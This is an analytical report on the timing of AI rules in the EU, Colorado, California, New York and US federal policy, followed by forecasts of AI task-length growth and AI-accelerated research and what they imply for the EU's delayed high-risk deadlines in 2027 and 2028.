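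The consumer organisation BEUC and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected to the delay. The two campaign groups called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". In the Commission's consultation, many business representatives asked for later dates, while citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need for them. Data protection and discrimination law still protects people whom AI systems assess for jobs or loans, but these people must wait another 16 months for the Act's specific safeguards.

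The supporters' best argument is that small companies may be unable to afford to work out what the Act requires before harmonised standards appear. No company has to follow these standards, but without them each must interpret the Act itself and be able to defend its interpretation to an inspector. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, and may only have to redo some of the work once the standards are available.

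This argument doesn't justify delaying every duty. For example, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and they don't need a technical standard to do that. The legislators could have let such duties apply in August 2026 and delayed only the technical requirements. They postponed both, which was simpler but left people without protections that companies could already have provided.

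Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk providers and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and postponed the rules. On this view, companies will face the same excessive requirements in December 2027, even if every standard is ready.

The legislators did not mention progress in AI among their reasons for the new dates. The lack of readiness was real, but politics affected how they responded to it. EU leaders had been calling for a "simplification revolution" since November 2024, before CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline. The legislators also softened the literacy duty and moved machinery out of the high-risk rules, though the late standards required neither change. They might have sought some relief for companies even if the standards had arrived on time, but their case for a 16-month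 delay would have been much weaker.

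## American deadlines: Colorado, California, New York and withdrawn federal rules

Colorado's 2024 AI act, the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules, was also delayed. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or insurance, and was due to apply from 1 February 2026. Legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, then replaced the act with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. California and New York regulated the developers of the largest models, and the dates announced when their governors signed the laws have not changed so far. Two federal rules were withdrawn after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025.

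### Colorado's act

Governor Jared Polis signed the act, Senate Bill 24-205, on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", according to his letter quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). He warned that compliance would be complex and that differing state laws could hamper innovation, and he wanted legislators to refine the act in the 20 months before it was due to take effect.

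Colorado legislators failed to agree on substantive amendments to the state's AI law in 2025, and in a special session that August they changed only its effective date. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the date from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026. Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records that the bill went from introduction to signature in three days. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025), the delay was meant to give legislators more time to consider substantive amendments in the 2026 session.

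Polis set up a working group in October 2025. In mid-March 2026 it published a proposal, which the legislature adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block the 2024 act, arguing, among other things, that it would force developers to change their models' answers to fit the state's views. The Justice Department joined the case, alleging that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex but exempt some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025.

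On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protected companies from penalties for anything they did until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Companies therefore no longer had to fear the June date. The lawsuit can't have prompted the rewrite, because the working group had published its proposal three weeks before xAI sued.

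Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirements on how companies govern their AI. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people before it uses automated technology to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain within 30 days what role the technology played. People can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), James Coleman, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with". The privacy group EPIC objected that the replacement removed important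 safety and testing requirements.

Read literally, the new act does not repeal the 2024 act until 1 January 2027. Most of the new act takes effect on that date, and the few exceptions, mostly provisions on rulemaking, do not include the repeal. The 2024 act's duties therefore seem to have started to apply on 30 June 2026, six months before the repeal. This made little practical difference after the court's order, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 act as "never implemented".

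### Colorado's new date

The replacement depends much less on forecasts of AI than the EU's law does. It covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to help decide about someone, from old scoring formulas to large language models. It also applies to every covered decision made from 1 January 2027, however old the system is. An employer in Denver therefore can't rely on an exemption for an older CV-sorting program, though one in Dublin can.

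An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants has to inform them. The chatbot's developer has to supply documents only if it marketed or configured the product for such decisions. This avoids holding a developer responsible for uses it never intended, but the employer may have little to tell a rejected applicant about how the chatbot works.

AI progress is most likely to cause problems for an exemption covering tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A language model can influence a recruiter's decision through what it includes in a summary, without giving a score or ranking. The attorney general may write rules on when an output "materially influences" a decision, and those rules will probably have to address such summaries.

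Legislators told the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day companies must start to comply, and budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the work. The department issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the final text would appear only shortly before the deadline and asked for twelve months after publication. The department offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

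The Chamber's complaint about the timing is fair, even though the businesses it represents would gain from a delay. Colorado has repeated the EU's mistake of setting a date that applies whether or not the detailed rules exist. The consequences should be milder than in the EU because companies can post a notice without a technical standard, and until 2030 most of them get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general sues.

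### The 2023 executive order's reporting threshold

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 training operations that California and New York later used. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very large models. Until the department set its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests.

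Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could train a reportable model in about a month. It would perform 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days at its rated speed, or in 29 days at 40% of that speed.

No known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had used about 2 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI. Extending that figure at Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.6-fold a year would have put the first model above the threshold in spring 2024. The first one on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, ten months later than this forecast.

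Trump had revoked the order four weeks earlier, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed another order describing existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The reporting duty had lasted about a year. Because it covered training plans, companies may have reported Grok-3 and similar models before release, but the government did not publish the reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when the administration changed.

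An election forecast could have predicted the revocation, though a forecast of AI capability could not. The Republican Party's platform promised in July 2024 to repeal the order. From then on, the order's chance of remaining in force through the winter was roughly Trump's chance of losing, which most forecasts put near even.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. This export rule would have required licences for sending advanced AI chips to most of the world. It included broad exemptions for eighteen close allies, a near-total ban for countries under American arms embargoes, and limited quantities for other countries. The Commerce Department gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to prepare for most of the requirements.

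The framework also controlled the export of model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. It exempted openly published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. Unlike the computer export limits of the 1990s, this limit would have risen automatically as open models improved. On 15 May 2025 it would have applied to very few models. Grok-3 was the only released model that Epoch AI put above the threshold, and Claude Opus 4 came out a week later.

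On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group. Chip makers had raised similar objections since January. Companies that had spent four months preparing for the framework never had to comply with it, although older controls on chips for China remained.

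### California's Senate Bill 53

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a 10^26 threshold and appointed experts to advise on a new approach. Legislators drew on the experts' report for Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect 94 days later, on 1 January 2026.

California's law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. National Law Review's *California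 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that they must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and regularly send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law therefore covers some internal use that the EU may have trouble regulating.

Three months was enough because companies mainly had to disclose what they were already doing. Several large developers had published voluntary safety frameworks by 2025, and companies didn't need to wait for a technical standard. The short gap also limited what legislators had to predict. At 4.6-fold a year, the largest training run grows about 1.5-fold in 94 days, compared with almost 14-fold in the 20 months that Colorado originally allowed.

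California does not publish a list of covered models, and developers rarely disclose their compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven models above 10^26. The leading models on 1 January 2026 included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A company with even one model above the threshold must publish a framework, so each model's own compute matters only for the reports on individual new models.

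### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The department can only advise, unlike the European Commission, which can amend the EU's threshold.

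Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the factors that the department must consider. Under these factors, the test should be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definitions should apply to developers "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" with ample resources. That favours raising the threshold as the largest models grow. Yet the text of SB 53 in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also states that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. If the department follows its instructions, the legislature will have to address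 that risk separately.

The review's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and California's official register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing in August 2026. Most California laws take effect on the first of January after they pass, so a recommendation made this winter would ordinarily change the definition in January 2028 at the earliest. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 47 models will be above 10^26 operations by then.

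### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The act originally covered only models that had used both more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the cost threshold would eventually have become the stricter one and kept the law closer to the frontier without an amendment.

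Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after securing a promise of changes. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

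New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's 10^26 definition without the cost test. Revenue now determines which companies count as large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The shared definition makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but its compute threshold stays fixed until legislators change it. More companies may also pass the revenue threshold as they grow.

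The act applies from 1 January 2027, a little over a year after Hochul first signed it and nine months after the amendment. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for that date is 24 models above 10^26. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are probably among the models in scope, though their developers' published figures are not enough to confirm this. If the trend has held, the largest training run will have grown almost fivefold since the first signing, but the definition will still cover the models legislators had in mind, along with more of the models trained with less compute.

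### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption, but it had not done so for AI by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funding to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

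An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states but can't repeal their laws, and this one did not deter the states much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that New York enacted the RAISE Act within days of the order. By June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

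In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 act as pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority. By then Colorado had replaced its act, before any court ruled on the Justice Department's arguments, so this theory remains largely untested.

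Bills in Congress would do more, but they differ in how much state law they would displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models.

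Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly cover risk transparency and incident reporting. Colorado's replacement law would be less likely to be blocked, since the bill preserves state rules for companies that use AI. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. The effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act would then depend on who decides which law is more protective.

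Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to persist but sees a chance of a federal standard. Congress is very unlikely to pass one before 1 January, so New York's law and Colorado's replacement law should take effect on time unless a court intervenes.

### Causes and the length of the gap

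The table gives the time that each rule's makers allowed before it was due to apply, and the main cause of what happened.

| Rule | Signed or issued | Due to apply | Gap | Outcome by December 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, reporting duty | 30 October 2023 | 28 January 2024 | 3 months | Revoked after about a year | Politics |
| Colorado's 2024 act | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | 20 months | Moved, then replaced | Politics |
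| AI Diffusion Framework | 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 4 months | Dropped two days before | Politics |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months | Applied on time | Political agreement and readiness |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12 months | Date stands | Political agreement |
| Colorado's replacement | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 7½ months | Date stands, rules unfinished | Political agreement |

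AI progress did not decide any of these outcomes. Polis complained about complexity partly because he doubted that companies could comply, but Colorado's legislators moved the date because they could not agree on what the law should require. EU legislators had a practical reason for delay that Colorado's legislators did not, because standards were missing.

California's law survived a short gap between adoption and effect, but the AI Diffusion Framework did not. The framework's four-month gap began five days before a change of government, and the new administration could drop the framework without a vote in Congress. California's governor and legislature stayed the same between signature and effect, and reversing the law would have taken another bill. A short gap gives opponents less time to act, but it doesn't protect a rule if they are about to take office.

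The disagreement that later ended Colorado's act also partly caused its long gap. Legislators could pass the act in 2024 because there was time to change it afterwards. With a three-month gap, they might have had to settle the dispute first, as California did after Newsom's veto, or they might have passed nothing. Shorter gaps probably help when the sponsors and the governor already agree on the text. In Colorado they did not, and Polis's May 2024 letter was good reason to doubt the effective date.

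## What forecasts imply for December 2027 and August 2028

The EU's high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. If past trends continue, the best AI models will be able to finish software tasks that take a person three to eleven working weeks by December 2027. Most of the products that national inspectors check will contain older models, some of which developers have already released.

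### Extending the task-length trend

Projections can start on 20 November 2026 with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the working week that Faisal reported. They can use either the recent doubling time of 3.6 months or the older one of seven months. The start date is 12.4 months before 2 December 2027 and 20.4 months before 2 August 2028. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the projected horizon is 40 × 2^(12.4/*d*) hours on the first date and 40 × 2^(20.4/*d*) hours on the second.

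| Doubling time | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 435 hours (11 working weeks) | 2,000 hours (a working year) |
| 7 months | 137 hours (3½ working weeks) | 300 hours (7½ working weeks) |

A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, found that pace in recent models and roughly threefold annual growth before 2024. The slower rate in the table is close to the pre-2024 trend, and the expert panel's spring 2026 forecast implied about the same rate.

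Legislators postponed the rules for listed areas by 16 months. Over that period, task length grows about 22-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months and about fivefold if it doubles every seven. The lower figure is probably already too low, because task length seems to have doubled between August and late November. Even if growth then slowed to a seven-month doubling, task length would grow nearly sevenfold over the 16 months. For regulated products, the delay is one year, in which task length grows tenfold at the faster pace and a little over threefold at the slower one.

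Companies that want to sell a dependable product care more about success rates above 50%. Before its update, METR last measured an 80% horizon in May 2026, when Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Starting from that value, the 80% horizon would be about 116 hours on 2 December 2027 at the faster pace and 20 hours at the slower one. On 2 August 2028, it would be about 540 or 44 hours. A bank is unlikely to accept a system that mishandles one application in five, so the tasks that companies can safely hand over will be shorter than these horizons.

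### Reasons the trend may not hold

Measurements of AI progress may fail before the progress itself stops. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe models' abilities as "getting harder to measure". To time a person on a single 435-hour task, METR would have to pay them for 11 weeks. If three people each attempted 20 such tasks at $100 an hour, it would cost $2.6 million. A 2,000-hour task takes a person about a year, so anyone who needs the result by August 2028 would have to start timing by August 2027. METR can ask experts to estimate the times instead, but those estimates are noisy.

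An error in the starting value changes every projection by the same factor. If the November figure is uncertain by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for earlier horizons, the faster projection for December 2027 could be from about 190 to 1,000 hours. A 10% error in the doubling time has a smaller effect on the December 2027 projection, giving 350 to 570 hours, but by August 2028 the range is 1,400 to 3,100 hours.

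Very long time horizons are also hard to interpret. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer relied on time horizons alone to forecast when AI will replace human programmers, because they did not know which horizon would correspond to that point, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes engineers at the leading companies, subtract one to get the gain, and extrapolate the gain's growth. For example, an engineer who works three times as fast has a gain of two. If the gain doubles to four, the engineer works five times as fast.

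Progress could slow down. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets. A company that raises its share from 5% to 50%, for example, increases it tenfold, but after that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total spending. The figures for November 2026 show no slowdown yet, but the prediction could still come true in 2027. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until July 2027 and every seven months after that, it would reach about 270 hours on 2 December 2027 and 600 on 2 August 2028.

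Electricity is another limit. In a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the total capacity of hyperscale data centres (those with at least 100 megawatts) to grow about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 at the end of 2030. This is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run has been growing 4.6-fold a year. If the experts are right, most of any similar growth will have to come from better chips, longer runs and a larger share of the available power. Large data centres take years to plan and connect, and companies have already committed to much of the capacity they will use in 2027, so a power shortage is more likely to affect the August 2028 forecast than the December 2027 one.

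Progress has also outpaced earlier trends. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, started rising 90% faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend from that month would have predicted only about half of the gain over the next two years. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. A larger question for 2027 is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

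### METR's study of research at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They examined internal data and interviewed employees. Their main public measure was an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's index, which let them include the company's unreleased models.

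Until October 2025, Anthropic's best models had gained about 15 points a year on this index. Over the following year they gained about 29 points, which METR estimated as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that guess was. Other causes probably played a part when the faster pace began in late 2025.

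Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Readers have to take the 80% figure on trust, although the estimate of 1.9 has at least some published support.

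The study would have been harder to do from public data. Anthropic's internal models make it much less plausible that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Mythos, though Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the released models could see it that way. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, but several close observers had expected a smaller speed-up, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

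Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which applies when the company observes or expects AI to double the rate at which its models improve. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic told investors it might reach the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it declared that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

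### How much faster researchers must be working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

The argument treats yearly progress as the sum of *a*, the contribution of better algorithms, and *c*, the contribution of more training compute. If progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must contribute 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, or 2*a* + *c*. That is 2 + *c*/*a* times their previous contribution. This factor is 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

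Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same number of experiments, tripling output takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a 12-fold gain.

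The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often misjudge their own productivity and the calculation is sensitive to the assumption about experiments. If labour had an exponent of 0.3 instead of one half, a 2.5-fold increase in research output would need about 21 times as much labour. For any exponent below one, though, labour must grow by a larger factor than research output. A regulator who hears that AI has "doubled" progress should therefore assume that it has changed researchers' daily work by much more than that.

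In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the evidence that AI will soon do most AI research much stronger than the evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For acceleration to continue without more chips, better models must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more research even though experiments are scarce, and the research must yield still better models. METR's results suggest that the first of these links is stronger than Davidson had thought. They also count against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power would prevent even a doubling of the pace of progress. But such a shortage could still limit progress at three or five times the old pace, and some new algorithms may only work in larger training runs.

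### What the acceleration does to the projections

The simplest adjustment for METR's study, halving the 3.6-month doubling time, would give a horizon of about 4,700 hours in December 2027. It would probably count some of the acceleration twice, because the models behind the 3.6-month figure already benefited from it.

A safer calculation starts from the trend before the acceleration. In 2025, time horizons doubled about every 135 days. If they had since begun to grow 1.9 times as fast, they would now double every 71 days, or 2.3 months. The November doubling time of 3.6 months implies growth only about a quarter faster than in 2025, so horizons for public models have sped up much less than Anthropic's internal index.

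There are several possible explanations. The 3.6-month figure may be an average that includes months before the acceleration. Anthropic's strongest models may not have been on sale when METR tested public ones. Or a one-point rise in the index may now correspond to less growth in task length than it used to. If either of the first two is right, public models are due to catch up in 2027, and a doubling time of 2.3 months would be a reasonable high forecast. At that rate, task length would reach 1,600 hours on 2 December 2027 and about 17,000 hours, more than eight working years, on 2 August 2028.

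If the acceleration compounds, a fixed doubling time no longer applies. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, *n* doublings take 36 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. In 12.4 months, that gives four doublings and a horizon of about 640 hours, not far above the ordinary projection of 435. In 20.4 months, it gives almost eight doublings and about 9,800 hours, nearly five times the ordinary projection. A small amount of compounding would therefore matter much more for the second deadline than for the first.

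### Forecasts of AI that replaces researchers

Five days after METR published its study, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they define roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

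They used METR's figures to calculate how much of the speed-up AI causes. Total progress is 1.9 times the old rate, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, so the AI-driven pace is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast date |
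|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in AI's "research taste", its skill in choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
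| The group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These five methods are not fully independent, since they draw heavily on data from one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains, or if METR's index overstates progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. The February date is the least robust. It moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

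Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up below 4% even in its most aggressive forecast. The group concluded that its model had been wrong, and it may well have been. But a gap this large could also mean that the measurement was too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the AI-driven pace would be only 1.24 times the old one, within the range Greenblatt had expected.

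The group's dates have also moved a long way within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that if the observed pace continued, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an earlier milestone than the superhuman researcher, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These moves were mostly in one direction, but a regulator planning for August 2028 should still expect the dates to move again before then.

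The expert panel's forecasts suggest that the economy will change much more slowly. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public all gave a median chance of 5% by the end of 2027, and experts put it at 50% only by the end of 2032. The median expert also expected recent entrants to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, half their share in 2019.

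The two sets of forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because a capable system could exist in December 2027 without having changed many companies. The panel also answered a year before METR's study was published. The panel's forecasts of test scores have usually been too low, but its forecasts of adoption have been closer. These are reasons to plan for frontier models closer to what the AI Futures Project expects, and for ordinary workplaces closer to what the panel expects.

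### From frontier models to regulated products

The high-risk rules exempt most older products, so a regulator forecasting what inspectors will see needs to know how old the models in new products are likely to be. For products launched on each date, the table gives the 50% time horizon of the best model available when the developer chose which model to use. The low end of each range assumes that time horizons double every seven months, and the high end assumes they double every 3.6 months.

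| Age of the model at launch | Product launched 2 December 2027 | Product launched 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 120–360 hours | 270–1,700 hours |
| 12 months | about 40 hours | 90–200 hours |
| 24 months | about 5 hours | about 20 hours |

If a product takes two years to develop, a regulator hardly needs a forecast, because the model it will use already exists. A product that reaches the market in December 2027 would contain something like Claude Opus 4.5. The 1995 Stanford study of American computer exports relied on the same kind of lag. The length of the delay in each industry is uncertain.

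Hiring software probably has the shortest delay. A company that rents access to a language model can switch to a new one in weeks, though from December 2027 it will have to test and document a high-risk system before selling it, which will add time. Longer task horizons let one system run a whole recruitment, from writing the advertisement to searching for candidates, interviewing them and proposing a shortlist. They won't much improve how well the software reads a CV, since that takes a recruiter only minutes. The Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, but a recruiter who sees only the shortlist, after an agent has taken thousands of steps, may have little idea why the agent left someone out.

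An employer could ask a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy instead of buying hiring software. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Many small employers could become providers without realising it. National authorities would then have to find thousands of employers instead of a few dozen software companies, and they won't find them by looking at which products are on sale.

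The models lenders use to score applicants may change little by 2027. Lenders must be able to justify their decisions to customers and supervisors, and a statistical formula with a few dozen inputs is easier to explain than a language model. Agents are more likely to take over the tasks around scoring, such as collecting documents, checking income and writing to applicants. An inspector would then have to decide whether an agent that chooses which documents to trust is part of the system that assesses creditworthiness.

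Medical devices have one of the longest delays. A manufacturer has to settle on a version of the model, gather evidence that the device is safe and works, and often wait for a certifying body to assess it. The shortage of certifying bodies may lengthen that wait. A device that goes on sale in August 2028 could easily contain a model from 2026 or earlier.

Machinery depends least on frontier AI. A camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes near must react within milliseconds, and it usually runs on a small computer inside the machine. A measure based on long software tasks is almost useless for judging how well such a system works. The Commission's progress on the separate requirements for machinery matters more to manufacturers than any forecast of AI.

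Hospitals and manufacturers that want to keep data on their own computers often use open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download. This adds another delay, because these models trail the best closed ones. A six-month lag makes a model's horizon about 1.8 times shorter if horizons double every seven months, and 3.2 times shorter if they double every 3.6 months. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than anything they sell, so even a regulator who tests every public model will not have tested the strongest ones.

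Time horizons also overstate how well models do ordinary work, as Hong's results suggest. According to METR, horizons for other kinds of work show similar exponential growth but start from different levels, and they probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If office work trails METR's software tasks by a factor of 30, roughly the gap in the internal data from OpenAI and Google, it is about five doublings behind, or nearly 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. An office agent in December 2027 would then handle tasks about as long as those software agents managed in the summer of 2026. Those tasks would still be long enough to include processing a loan application from start to finish.

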